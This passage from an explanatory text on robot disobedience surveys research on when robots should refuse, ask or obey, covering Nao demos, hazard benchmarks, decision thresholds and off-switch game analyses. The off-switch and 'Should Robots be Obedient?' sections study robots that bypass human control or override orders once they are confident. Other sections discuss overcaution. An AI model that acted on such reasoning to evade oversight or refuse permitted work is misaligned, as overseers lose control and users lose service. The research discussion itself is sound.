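The robot adopts a goal if it has an obligation to pursue it and no permission to decline. Two more rules grant that permission when a goal is unsafe (∃ means "there is at least one" and ∀ means "for every"):

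**∃α: hasEffect(φ, possibly(harmed(α))) ⇒ unsafe(φ)**

**unsafe(φ) ⇒ ∀α: per(α, ¬φ)**

If a goal could harm anyone, including the robot, it is unsafe, and anyone may decline it. In practice this permission works as a veto, because the first rule then no longer gives the robot the goal, however important the order. The rules contain no measure of severity, so a risk of scratching the robot's casing has the same effect as a risk of breaking a patient's hip.

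"Possibly" is also very broad. Almost any trip down a corridor could hurt someone, so a robot that knew every risk would never move. The robot that ran these rules could move because it knew hardly any. Ackerman's summary of the condition, in *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*, is that an action is okay if the robot doesn't know that it is dangerous.

### At the edge of the table

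Briggs and Scheutz tried the rules on a Nao, a humanoid robot about 58 cm tall, standing on a desk. It sat down and stood up on command. Then a person told it to walk forward when it was near the edge of the desk.

The robot had no belief about danger ahead, so it adopted the goal. Its walking program switched on the sonar, found nothing to stand on and reported failure. The robot answered that it couldn't walk forward because there was "no support ahead", and stored that fact.

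When the person repeated the order, the stored fact triggered a rule about edges, under which moving one metre forward could harm the robot if there is no support ahead and no exception applies. The goal was therefore unsafe, and the robot had permission to decline. It replied, "But, it is unsafe," and did not start walking.

The person then said, "I will catch you." The robot replied, "Okay," and no longer predicted harm, apparently because the promise counted as an exception to the edge rule. It stepped off the desk at the next order, and the person caught it.

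The two refusals sound alike but had different causes. The robot detected the drop only because its walking program included a sonar check. Without that check, it would have obeyed the first order and fallen. A hospital robot should gather this kind of evidence before it accepts an order.

The robot also accepted the promise without checking whether the person was close enough, had both hands free or had kept earlier promises. In Scientific American, Briggs and Scheutz call their robot "credulous" and admit that a malicious person could have tricked it into badly damaging itself. Trusting people this easily is acceptable in a demonstration with a robot weighing about four kilos, but not in a robot that lifts patients.

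Often, though, the robot should believe the person. In another demonstration, a person tells the robot to walk into a wall that they know isn't solid. Ackerman points out that if a robot explains why it is refusing, the person can supply the missing fact. A robot that ignored all such corrections might keep refusing safe instructions, such as to walk through a curtain.

A claim should change the robot's decision only if it would remove the danger and either the robot can confirm it or the speaker has authority over that fact. The promise to catch the Nao addressed the danger, and the robot could have checked for hands below the edge. In Alt's tests, the scripted operator insisted that "the fridge is fine" for the *Salmonella* culture, which did not address the contamination risk. If a nurse tells the hospital robot that the patient in the doorway is about to move, the robot can wait until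 its scanner shows an empty doorway.

### Feasible, safe, acceptable, efficient

Slavkovik and colleagues order the checks differently, asking in turn whether the task is feasible, safe, normatively acceptable and efficient. Feasibility covers knowledge and capacity. Safety is a separate check that distinguishes danger to the user, to the surroundings (including other people) and to the robot, so a designer can give a scratch on the robot's casing less weight than a person's broken hip. The normative check covers social role as well as law and ethics.

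The efficiency check adds the most, because it lets the robot decline when it has a more important duty or when another robot or person is better placed to do the task. The robot therefore needs to know how responsible each robot or person is for the task and how its own duties rank. Slavkovik and colleagues write that Briggs and Scheutz overlooked the robot's own schedule. This is slightly unfair, because the timing condition covers priority, but the 2015 rules include no method for comparing a new order with an existing duty.

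Refusing a task because another robot will do it can be risky. In one example, a cleaning robot refuses to wipe up a spill because another robot will clean that floor later. In a hospital, a patient could slip before then, and if each robot leaves the spill to the other, it may stay there all day. The robot should decline only once the other robot has confirmed that it is coming, and it should stand beside the spill until then.

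In either sequence, the hospital robot should check authority first, because a robot that explains to a stranger why a delivery is unsafe may reveal what it is carrying. The robot should obey an order to stop without going through the sequence.

### When to run the checks

Examining every order in full would slow the robot down, so Slavkovik and colleagues sketch three designs for deciding when to consider refusing:

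- A fixed list: the robot always refuses certain orders, defined by the situation, the kind of task or the person asking. This is easy to build and explain, but it misses whatever the designer forgot.
- Thresholds: the robot runs the checks when, for example, an order would interrupt a task, the battery is low or something about the order raises a normative concern. Experience can also change the answer, so a car might stop handing control to its driver at night after too many night-time accidents.
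- Learned patterns: the robot puts randomly chosen orders through the full sequence and learns which situations, tasks and users tend to lead to a refusal.

Learning from random samples is slow when unsuitable orders are rare. Suppose the hospital robot receives 500 orders a day, one in 1,000 is unsuitable, and the robot examines 5% of them. On average, it would examine one unsuitable order every 40 days and carry out 19 others in the meantime. Thresholds work sooner, but the robot has to notice a sign of trouble before it examines an order.

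A hospital can combine the three. The robot can run the quick checks, such as the badge, the battery and the ward's isolation record, on every order. A fixed list can cover orders the robot must never accept, such as carrying a patient's medicine to a visitor. The slower plan checker can examine any order that involves medicine, an unfamiliar object or a new destination. Learned patterns may add to the orders that the plan checker examines but should never remove any.

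### A green light, a glass of water, a U-turn and a beer

A blind person at a crossing tells a robot guide dog to go. The light is green, but a driver is running the red light. Under both schemes the robot should refuse because the order is unsafe, but it first has to judge whether the driver will stop. Someone walking at 1.2 m/s needs almost seven seconds to cross an eight-metre road, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 93 metres in that time. Most drivers within that distance will stop, so a robot that waited for all of them would often wait needlessly and might never cross a busy road. A driver who brakes gently, at 3 m/s², needs about 32 metres to stop. If a car is still travelling at full speed 25 metres away, the robot therefore has good reason to stay on the pavement.

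However, the blind person still wants to get across. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the interaction between a guide and its handler as a game in which only the guide can tell harmful moves from harmless ones. The guide gains a point for refusing a harmful move and loses a point for refusing a harmless move or obeying a harmful one. It can therefore score best in a "safety trap", a set of places from which no safe moves lead to the destination. There it can keep gaining points indefinitely for preventing harm, while the handler never arrives.

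Hornig and Mirsky show that if a safe route exists, a handler who keeps asking for moves towards the destination will reach it. They see it as an advantage that the guide needs no reward for arriving. But their model assumes that the surroundings never change and the guide makes no mistakes. On a real street, a designer should probably reward arrival too, and have the robot tell its handler when a car has passed.

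In the second case, one patient asks the nurse robot for water while another is in cardiac arrest. Fetching water is feasible, safe and allowed. Briggs and Scheutz's timing condition would prevent this only if the robot already had the goal of helping the other patient, but nobody has ordered it to help. The robot therefore needs a standing duty to respond to emergencies.

Slavkovik and colleagues' sequence would place this refusal under efficiency, but elsewhere in the paper they group the case with those where obeying would cause direct, serious harm, which fits a cardiac arrest better. The safety check should therefore cover what could happen if the robot left, as well as what could happen if it did the task. This wider check would also stop the care robot from leaving the sleeping woman in the park to buy a pizza. The nurse robot should call the emergency team at once, help if it can,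 and tell the thirsty patient that the water will be delayed.

A harder case is a passenger who tells a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn because they need to get to hospital. Another passenger wants the same turn to save time, and argues that the street is empty and has no cameras. Under both schemes the car refuses both orders because the turn is illegal, and neither scheme gives it a way to weigh the illness against the law. Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) suggests that a car might break its speed limits if a passenger has a medical crisis.

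That is defensible if the crisis is real, but a passenger can falsely say "I'm ill" as easily as "I will catch you", and other road users would share the risk. The car should first look for a legal way to help. If the next legal turn adds 40 seconds, it should take that turn and call the emergency services on the way, but if the detour adds 15 minutes, a person should decide.

In the last case, an alcoholic homeowner asks an assistant robot for a beer. Slavkovik and colleagues trace this example to *Roboethics as a Design Challenge*, which describes a competition to program a simulated home robot. The paper's own example is easier because an underage family member wants the alcohol, so the robot can follow the law. The homeowner breaks no law and mostly risks their own health.

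People disagree about such cases, and their answers depend on who owns the robot. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll of 325 people about Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic whose doctor has advised her to stop drinking. More than three quarters thought the robot should obey her at least some of the time if she owned it, but fewer than half thought so if somebody else owned it. When asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly.

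A poll can't show what is right, and a check for "normative permissibility" requires someone to choose the norm first. Refusal isn't always safe either, because a dependent drinker who stops suddenly can have seizures. One respondent proposed that the patient and the doctor program the robot together. This is probably the best answer, provided that Emma agrees to the rules while sober and can change them later.

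### Orders that are harmless one at a time

Scheutz, in *Why robots need to be able to say no*, describes a kitchen robot standing behind a chef. Someone tells it to lift a knife and walk forward. Both actions are ordinary, and "walk forward" would pass a check of those words alone. The plan checker's record of objects therefore has to carry over between orders, so that it still shows the knife in the robot's hand when the second order comes.

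In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested current models on this kind of sequence. In one task, a pan has been heating, and a person tells a robot arm to move it onto a wooden board and then says, "Put the pan in my hands." Such sequences were one of five kinds of risk tested. Across all five, the six models had harm rates between 9% and 77%, counting near misses such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

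To reduce the harm, Zhu and colleagues added checks on the whole task, on each action, and just before a critical step such as pouring or opening the gripper. Harm fell for all six models, and four caused none on the physical robot, which was tested on only 13 tasks. The action check covers only the last five actions. The task check also includes earlier orders, which matters because a pan can stay hot for much longer than five actions.

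Recognising a dangerous action is also easier than planning a long task that avoids dangerous actions. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on written descriptions of homes that contained 12 hazards on average, such as a metal spoon in a microwave. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99% of dangerous single actions but completed 78% of the long tasks safely. The other models each completed less than 65% of the long tasks safely.

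Newer models may do better than these, but small errors still accumulate. The tasks took about 22 steps on average. A robot that handled each step safely 99% of the time would complete 22 steps safely only about 80% of the time, if its mistakes were independent.

A robot can sometimes object before it receives a dangerous order. In an example from Mirsky, a handler asks a guide robot to take the next turn, which is safe but leads to a crossing the handler can't safely use. The robot works out the handler's destination and likely route, checks the route against its standing duty to keep the handler safe, and proposes another. If it objects at the turn, the handler doesn't have to walk back from the crossing. But if the robot guesses the destination wrongly, it will object to a journey the handler hadn't planned, so it should first ask where the handler is going.

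### One instruction through every check

At 14:10, a nurse on ward 4 puts a box of antibiotics in the hospital robot's drawer, taps her badge and enters her PIN. She says, "Take these to ward 6 and leave them outside the door." The robot also has to collect blood samples from ward 5 and get them to the laboratory by 14:40.

| Check | Evidence | Finding | What would change the response |
|---|---|---|---|
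| Authority | Badge, PIN and shift roster | She is on duty and may send medicine | A visitor asks: refuse and pass the request to a nurse |
| Knowledge | Order, label on the box and hospital map | The label matches, but ward 6 has two doors: ask which one | Only one door: continue |
| Capacity | Battery, drawer sensor and lift status | The robot can make the trip | Low battery: offer another robot |
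| Safety | Isolation record, cameras and a list of side effects | Ward 6 is open, but a child could take the box: offer an alternative | A patient is lying in the corridor: alert staff at once |
| Norms | Hospital rules on medicine | A nurse must receive the box in person: offer the same alternative | The hospital has recalled the medicine: refuse and alert the pharmacy |
| Other duties | Task list and positions of other robots | There is time for both jobs | Too little time: ask which is more urgent, or pass one to another robot |

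To check for side effects, a designer could borrow from the method in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, which examines the task, the environment and the user for four kinds of hazard: physical, psychological, operational and consequential. Consequential hazards come from actions that look safe but leave a dangerous situation behind, such as putting medicine down in a public corridor.

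The robot can deal with both problems in one reply: "I can't leave medicine unattended. Shall I hand it to a nurse at the main door?" *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Mayol-Cuevas, 2022) describes a handheld robot that also combined a refusal with a suggestion. When its user tried to pick up a black tile that the pattern didn't need, the robot refused and pointed to the red tiles, so the user didn't have to find the mistake alone.

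The nurse agrees, and the robot sets off. It needs nine minutes to reach ward 6, four more to reach ward 5 and six to reach the laboratory. Even with a five-minute wait for someone to take the antibiotics, the samples would arrive at 14:34. If nobody on ward 6 comes within those five minutes, the robot should alert the shift leader, keep the drawer locked and ask the fleet server to send another robot for the samples.

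It also has to check the isolation record for ward 6 again before going in. Each finding is an estimate, so the designer has to decide how sure the robot must be before it acts.

The robot should record which check led to each refusal. Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022), in *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, warn against confusing true disobedience with behaviour that doesn't match the order. If a broken microphone keeps the robot from hearing a harmful order, the robot hasn't refused it. A hospital that counted this as a refusal would overestimate how well its checks work.

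### Objections to letting a robot judge its orders

One objection is that rules can't list every harm. Alt gives the example of pouring a clear liquid into a waste beaker, which is routine in a laboratory but dangerous if the liquid is bleach and the beaker holds acid.

A language model can recognise many dangers that no rule mentions, but the models in Alt's tests often flagged a danger and acted anyway. A separate program should therefore turn the model's warning into a veto, as the first rule of Briggs and Scheutz does.

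Training on examples of refusal can help too. In *HazardArena*, it cut the rate at which a real robot arm completed dangerous tasks from 39.6% to 0.4%, while its success on safe tasks stayed about the same (46.0% before and 47.4% after). The tests covered five families of tasks, so they don't show how the arm would respond to a new kind of danger. For orders that neither rules nor training cover, the hospital robot can ask a person. This is practical for a robot that mostly carries familiar items to familiar places, but a household robot would have to ask too often.

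Critics can also object that the hard part is predicting what an action will do, and Scheutz agrees that this is hard. A ball thrown out of a window may land harmlessly in the yard or roll into a busy street and make a driver swerve. A child could also trick the robot by pretending to play catch and then ducking in front of the open window.

Robots are getting better at predicting purely physical events. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi et al., 2026) used a model that predicts from images how objects will fall or push each other. A simulated four-legged robot stayed safe in 99.3% of trials with these predictions, compared with 43.3% when it considered only the obstacles' current positions. These physical predictions wouldn't show that the child means to duck, but the robot doesn't need to know that if it can turn and throw the ball away from the window. Finding an action with no serious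 bad outcome is often easier than predicting exactly what the original action would do.

The hardest objection to answer is that a robot which judges its users may treat adults like children. Asking who bears the risk helps. In an example from Scientific American, a man who is late for a meeting orders his car to speed up on black ice. The car should refuse, because the driver coming the other way hasn't agreed to the danger. But if a patient who can make his own decisions wants to walk to the window against advice, the robot may warn him and tell a nurse, but it shouldn't block his way.

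Too much caution can also make the robot less useful to the people it should protect. Zhu and colleagues found that some models handled scenes with people well in simulation but became overly cautious when real people were near the physical robot. A care robot fails at its job if it won't hand a patient a cup of water because a person is within reach. Before the robot arrives, the hospital should agree with patients and staff on which choices the robot must leave to the patient, such as whether to finish lunch or stay up late.

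## Decide when the robot is unsure

Checking an instruction often gives the robot only a probability. The hospital robot may be 97% sure that a label says "antibiotics", or fairly sure that the woman in the doorway will step aside. It can then carry out the order, ask a person or refuse. The best choice depends on how likely harm is, how bad it would be and how much trouble asking would cause.

### A textbook calculation

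The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose the robot gains 1 point for carrying out a harmless order, loses 99 for carrying out a harmful one and scores 0 for refusing. A question costs 0.1 and always reveals whether the order is harmful. If p is the probability of harm, the average scores are:

- Comply: (1 − p) × 1 − p × 99 = 1 − 100p
- Ask: (1 − p) × 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 − p
- Refuse: 0

The robot should comply if p, the chance of harm, is below 0.1/99 (about 0.001), ask if p is between that and 0.9, and refuse if p is higher, because each choice scores highest in that range. If the robot couldn't ask, it would comply when p was below 0.01 and refuse otherwise.

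These limits move when the person gives wrong answers or takes a long time to reply:

| Person who answers | Comply below | Ask between | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, question costs 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% and 90% | 90% |
| Wrong 5% of the time, question costs 0.1 | 0.16% | 0.16% and 14% | 14% |
| Always right but slow, question costs 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.5% and 50% | 50% |
| Wrong 5% of the time and slow | 0.6% | 0.6% and 8% | 8% |

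Wrong answers mainly affect the upper limit, because a mistaken "yes" to a harmful order loses 99 points. Slow answers make the robot comply more readily, because waiting uses up much of the delivery's value. If asking a question loses 0.99 points or more, it is never worthwhile. A hospital with too few people to answer would therefore get a robot that takes more risks, even though nobody changed its safety settings.

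The calculation also assumes that refusing an order does no harm. That is roughly true for a box of printer paper but not for a defibrillator, so the hospital needs to weigh the harm of refusing differently for different errands. The lower limit is also hard to check. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 accepted orders is harmful, the hospital would need about 3,000 consecutive accepted orders with no harmful ones.

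### From costs to a working robot

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, built this kind of calculation into a component for language-model robots. It sorts instructions into four kinds and gives each response a loss, so lower numbers are better:

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot estimates the probability of each kind of order and picks the response with the lowest average loss. If an order can only be clear or unsafe, the robot carries it out when the chance that it is unsafe is below one in 19, or about 5%. That limit is far too lax for a machine that could break a patient's hip. Derner leaves the loss values to the operator, and raising the worst loss from 20 to 100 lowers the limit to about 1%.

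To get the probabilities, the component has the language model classify the order ten times and rate its ambiguity, feasibility and risk. A statistical formula, fitted to household instructions, then combines the answers. The ten classifications alone would be too coarse. For example, if orders classified as "clear" all ten times were actually clear 94% of the time, the robot would never carry out anything, because the loss table requires 94.7%. In two of the six model set-ups that Derner tested, a version that relied only on the classifications never carried out a clear instruction.

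On new household instructions, the full version had an average loss of 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for a direct prompt, a prompt that stated the costs, and an unguarded robot agent. In two new settings, a production cell and a mobile robot, it did significantly better in only half of the comparisons, though never significantly worse. It carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions, but the true rate at which it would carry out such instructions could still be about 2%. The tests used written scenes and small models, and each decision took eleven model responses instead of one.

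A designer can also let software learn when to comply, as *When Robots Say No* (2025) does, but somebody still has to choose the penalties the software learns from.

Whether a robot should ask for help after a failure also depends on the penalties for asking and for choosing the wrong repair. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, simulated a robot arm that had, for example, dropped an object and had to work out why. The right repair carries a penalty of 1, choosing the wrong one first adds 10, and asking a question adds 3. The person gives the right cause 80% of the time, an unhelpful answer 15% of the time and a wrong cause 5% of the time. Under these assumptions, the robot should ask if its own diagnosis is right less than 59% of the time. This limit rises to 82% if the penalty for a question is 1 and falls to 24% if it is 6. If it is 10, the robot should never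 ask.

The six open models that Pathak and Krishna tested didn't behave this way. The models asked questions at about the same rate when the penalty for asking rose fourfold, and their stated confidence didn't indicate whether they were right. In three of six tests, moving the answer "cannot be determined" from the end of a list to the beginning cut its use from 78–100% to 0–6%. Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend basing the decision to ask on the model's measured accuracy instead of its confidence.

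An unsure robot can sometimes use its own sensors to find the answer instead of asking a person. Software that read a robot arm's force sensors identified the cause of a failed grip 99% of the time, while none of the camera-based methods got above 55%. A hospital robot that isn't sure whether its drawer is empty should weigh the drawer before it calls a nurse.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses similar arithmetic to examine when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot in the game wants what is best for the person but isn't certain what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

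Suppose the action is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −2 otherwise. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 on average. A person who always decides correctly allows only the good action, so deferring to that person yields 0.6. A person who errs a fifth of the time blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, which yields 0.6 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.32. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a robot that is 99% sure the action is good:

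| Robot's choice | 60% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −0.2 | 0.97 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Defer to a person who errs a fifth of the time | 0.32 | 0.788 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. But the benefit shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. When the robot is 99% sure, deferring to a perfect judge adds only 0.02, and deferring to a fallible one loses more than that. With the fallible person in this example, the robot stops deferring once it is more than about 89% sure.

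A robot can be right to bypass the person. In one example, a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But bypassing the person is dangerous when the robot is confident and wrong. If it is 99% sure of an action that is actually good only 60% of the time, it bypasses the person and gets −0.2 when it could have had 0.32.

The robot's confidence should match how often it is right. Making it doubt everything isn't a solution, because it would then stop at every doorway to call a nurse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the robot less valuable to the person, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

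The hospital robot's stop button works regardless of what the planner calculates, so the game is more useful for deciding which actions the robot should propose before taking them.

### A supervisor's two kinds of mistake

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. The best choice depends on just five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value when good, its average value when bad, and how often the person decides correctly in each case. In words:

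**Value of deferring = chance of good × chance the person allows it × gain − chance of bad × chance the person allows it × loss**

(The formula in their main theorem has a misprint, but the proof gives it correctly.)

The formula distinguishes a supervisor who blocks too much from one who allows too much. In the 60% example, a supervisor who blocks 40% of good actions but never allows a bad one yields 0.36. One who allows every good action and 40% of the bad ones yields 0.28, only slightly less. If the harm from a bad action is 99 instead of 2, the cautious supervisor still yields 0.36, but the permissive one yields about −15. A supervisor who approves everything adds nothing, because the result is the same as if the robot had acted without asking.

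A hospital should therefore measure both error rates for its own operators. It can include a few requests that operators should refuse in a training session and count how many they approve.

A careful operator can also be wrong because the camera picture is 20 seconds old. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to cases where the person and the AI each see only part of the situation. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot also uses a fallible person's earlier choices to learn what that person wants. In the hospital, the robot should send a current picture and the relevant record with its question, so the operator and the robot judge the same situation.

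### What blind obedience costs

Suppose a nurse tells the robot to take the east corridor. From hundreds of earlier orders, the robot has worked out that she wants the fastest route, which today is the west corridor. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied whether a robot should follow such an order. They define two quantities:

- **Obedience** is the probability that the robot follows the person's order.
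- **Autonomy advantage** is how much more the robot's own choice is worth to the person, on average, than the action the person ordered.

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero. Suppose the nurse picks the best route 80% of the time and each mistake loses her 1 point. A robot that knew her wishes perfectly would follow 80% of her orders and gain 0.2 points per order over a robot that followed all of them.

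Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot is blindly obedient only if the person is rational, meaning they always order the best available action. With such a person, the robot never has evidence that another action would suit them better. If the person sometimes errs, the robot can compare many orders and notice one that doesn't fit the others.

They also ran simulations in which the robot chose among 10 actions in each round. Each action had 10 features, and the person's wishes were represented by a weight for each feature. For a delivery, the features might include time, noise and battery use. The simulated person's orders usually favoured better actions but included random mistakes. The robot looked for the weights that best explained the orders so far.

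This robot did better than a blindly obedient one. As it learned, its advantage grew towards the maximum and it obeyed less. When the person made more mistakes, the robot had more to gain in the end but took longer to learn.

When the robot's model of the person's wishes lacked a feature, however, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. Suppose the nurse orders the robot to take the long corridor at night because the short one passes sleeping patients. A robot whose model leaves out noise would treat her order as a mistake, take the short corridor and wake the patients.

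Extra features did much less damage than missing ones. A robot that also considered the colour of the walls would at first obey more than it needed to, but could eventually learn that the colour doesn't matter. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

They also tested a way to detect when the robot's model is missing a feature. The robot always obeys the first ten orders, and for each one it works out what it would have done if that order were its only evidence. With the right features, it should nearly always agree with the person. If it often disagrees, its model probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying. This improved the results when features were missing and didn't worsen them when none were missing.

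Real mistakes are harder for the robot to handle than the random ones in these simulations. A nurse who doesn't know that the laboratory has moved will send the robot to the old address every time, and the robot may learn this as a preference. A ward also has dozens of nurses, so the robot gets far fewer orders from each than it would from one owner at home.

### When obedience endangers someone else

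Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience because their models of people are imperfect. This is good advice when a robot is choosing a corridor, because the person giving the order usually bears the consequences of a mistake.

It is much weaker when somebody else could get hurt. Their model counts only what the person giving orders wants, so an injury to a bystander matters only as much as that person cares about it. The model also assumes that the person knows the value of each action, which isn't true of the handler in Hornig and Mirsky's guide-dog game.

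The textbook's point values show how much a bias towards obedience could matter. Suppose the robot detects a possible danger to a bystander, and such warnings are right only one time in 20. Complying would lose 4 points on average, while asking would gain 0.85, so the robot should ask even though 19 of 20 such questions would be unnecessary.

The disobedient robot in the simulations replaces the order with an action it rates more highly. Mirsky describes a milder form of disobedience, in which a surgical robot pauses while suturing. For the hospital robot, pausing is usually safer than carrying out its own plan, because a person can still correct it. If it is blocking a fire door, it should move out of the way before pausing.

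A reasonable rule is to obey when a mistake would only waste time or cause inconvenience, and to pause and ask when it could injure someone who didn't give the order.

### Ask without agreeing to a wrong act

All of this assumes the robot recognises when to ask, but language models often guess instead. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, gave six models 6,069 instructions that a robot shouldn't carry out as given, each with a photograph. Some instructions referred to a missing object, for instance, and others to "the block" when there were several. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back in 39.0% of cases, and a Gemini model made for robots did so in 16.5%. When several objects fitted the description, the models held back only 2.6% of the time.

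Telling the robot model that it may decline or ask, and showing it some examples, raised how often it held back from 18.2% to 93.6% on a sample of 1,000 instructions. More reasoning did not help, and it made models in the GPT-5.4 family hold back less often. Newer models may do better. The benchmark contains no instructions that a robot should carry out without question, so a model that questioned every instruction would get a perfect score.

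A clarifying question can also wrongly suggest that the robot is willing to obey. If a visitor says "Bring me the tablets" and the robot asks "The white ones or the blue ones?", the visitor may reasonably conclude that the robot will bring one or the other. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, Jackson and Williams (2020) trace this problem to software that asks what an order means before checking whether any possible meaning is acceptable.

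The software first simulates each possible meaning of a command. If none is both feasible and permissible, the robot explains why and asks nothing. If only one is, the robot states its assumption and begins. If several are, it asks the person to choose among only those. For example, when someone says "Get the vase" and one of two vases is too fragile to move, the robot says it will fetch the plastic one and explains why it can't fetch the other.

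In a test of this, 80 people each watched one of two videos in which a man alone in an office tells a Pepper robot to steal the cash box. In one video, the robot asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it says it can't steal either because stealing is forbidden.

People who saw the second video rated the robot as more intelligent and its reply as more appropriate. They were also less likely to think the robot considered the theft permissible, and they rated the theft itself as less permissible. The evidence for that last effect was the weakest, with a Bayes factor of 18.7, meaning the data were about 19 times as likely if the effect was real as if it wasn't. The Bayes factors for the other three effects ranged from about 800 to 13,000.

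The second robot also refused outright, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of refusing from the benefit of avoiding a misleading question. The experiment also covered only one scripted theft, which participants watched but took no part in. Still, the method takes little work when an order has just a few possible meanings. Jackson and Williams note that "Take the thing to the place" could have hundreds, and the robot would then do better to say which words it didn't understand.

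Starting a task on an assumption is also risky if the robot has overlooked something, such as a third vase. They suggest waiting for confirmation when a wrong guess would be seriously harmful. The hospital robot should wait if the task involves medicine, but it can fetch a blanket right away.

### How often the robot should ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used way to turn a language model's confidence into a rule for when a robot should ask for help. It starts with a few hundred example situations, each labelled with the right action. The software records how much confidence the model gave the right action in each situation, then sets a cut-off that the right action would pass in, say, 85% of new cases. This method is called conformal prediction.

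When a new order arrives, the robot lists every action that passes the cut-off. If there is only one, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person for clarification. For example, if a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, both might pass, and the robot would ask which one the person means.

*ENCP* (2026) uses a related method for a simulated agent that follows directions through buildings. The results of both show how success rises with the amount of help:

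| Test | Help rate | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, kitchen robot | None | 51% |
| | 67% of tasks | 76% |
| Ren and colleagues, sorting toy food | None | 38% |
| | 92% of trials | 74% |
| *ENCP*, simulated navigation | None | 71.2% |
| | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| | 68.7% | 98.8% |

The first questions help the most. In *ENCP*, asking for help 6.4% of the time added 5.7 percentage points of success, while going from asking 32.3% of the time to 68.7% added only 7.7 points. The simulated helper never made a mistake, so a real one would add less. Ren and colleagues gave their robots many deliberately unclear orders and used much older language models, so a hospital robot should need less help.

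The 85% is an average, and it holds only if new orders resemble the examples and the person answers correctly. In one navigation test in *ENCP*, the standard version of the method kept the right action on its list only 85.4% of the time, against a target of 90%. The method also treats all mistakes alike. A robot could get every dangerous order wrong and still meet its target, as long as its mistakes total no more than 15% of orders, so the hospital still needs a separate limit based on harm.

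A robot that is unsure also needs to know what kind of help to request. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a robot arm uses conformal prediction to distinguish an unclear order from a task it can't do. Told to put a block in the hole on the person's "dominant-hand side", it asks which side that is. If none of the movements it can plan would work, it asks a person to guide the arm. In a cup-moving task, people had to help during 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% with an older automatic method. Clarifying questions raised success on unclear orders by 15 percentage points, a difference of only three trials out of 20.

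Even a cautious system can miss cases where it should ask. *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) tested 60 ambiguous requests. The system interpreted 35 correctly and flagged 16 as uncertain, but failed on the other nine without flagging them. If it had acted whenever it raised no flag, about one action in five would have been based on a misunderstanding, which is far too many for an operating theatre.

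A single score can hide this kind of failure. *PACT* (2026) divides a robot's accuracy by one plus the average number of questions it asks per step. A robot that is right 90% of the time and never asks scores 0.90. A second robot that is right 99% of the time but asks one question every five steps scores 0.99/1.2, or about 0.83. This ranking makes sense for setting a table, but for carrying medicine the second robot is clearly better.

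### Which question to ask, and what to do while waiting

A good question rules out as many possibilities as possible. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) gives the example of a robot helping to prepare breakfast, which asks whether the dish should be warm or chilled to distinguish oatmeal from parfait. If the hospital robot has four equally likely destinations, two on each floor, asking "Upstairs or downstairs?" always narrows them to two, whereas asking "Is it the pharmacy?" leaves three possibilities three times out of four.

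The same system avoids pestering people by penalizing interruptions heavily just after a question and less as time passes. This works well for questions about convenience, but the penalty should not apply to questions about possible harm. Otherwise, the robot might skip such a question because it had asked about a door a minute earlier.

A robot should confirm some orders even when they are clear. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) points out that a person may have given a command by mistake, and that carrying out an irreversible command removes the chance to take it back. The hospital robot can return from the wrong ward, but it can't recover tablets that a patient has swallowed. It should therefore ask for confirmation before it unlocks the drawer, but it needn't do so before setting off.

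This also reduces the delay from slow answers. If the robot doesn't know which door of ward 6 to use, it can start towards the ward and ask on the way. A two-minute wait for an answer then adds almost no time to a nine-minute trip. If nobody has answered by the time it arrives, it should keep waiting rather than treat silence as a yes.

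## Refuse, explain and allow override

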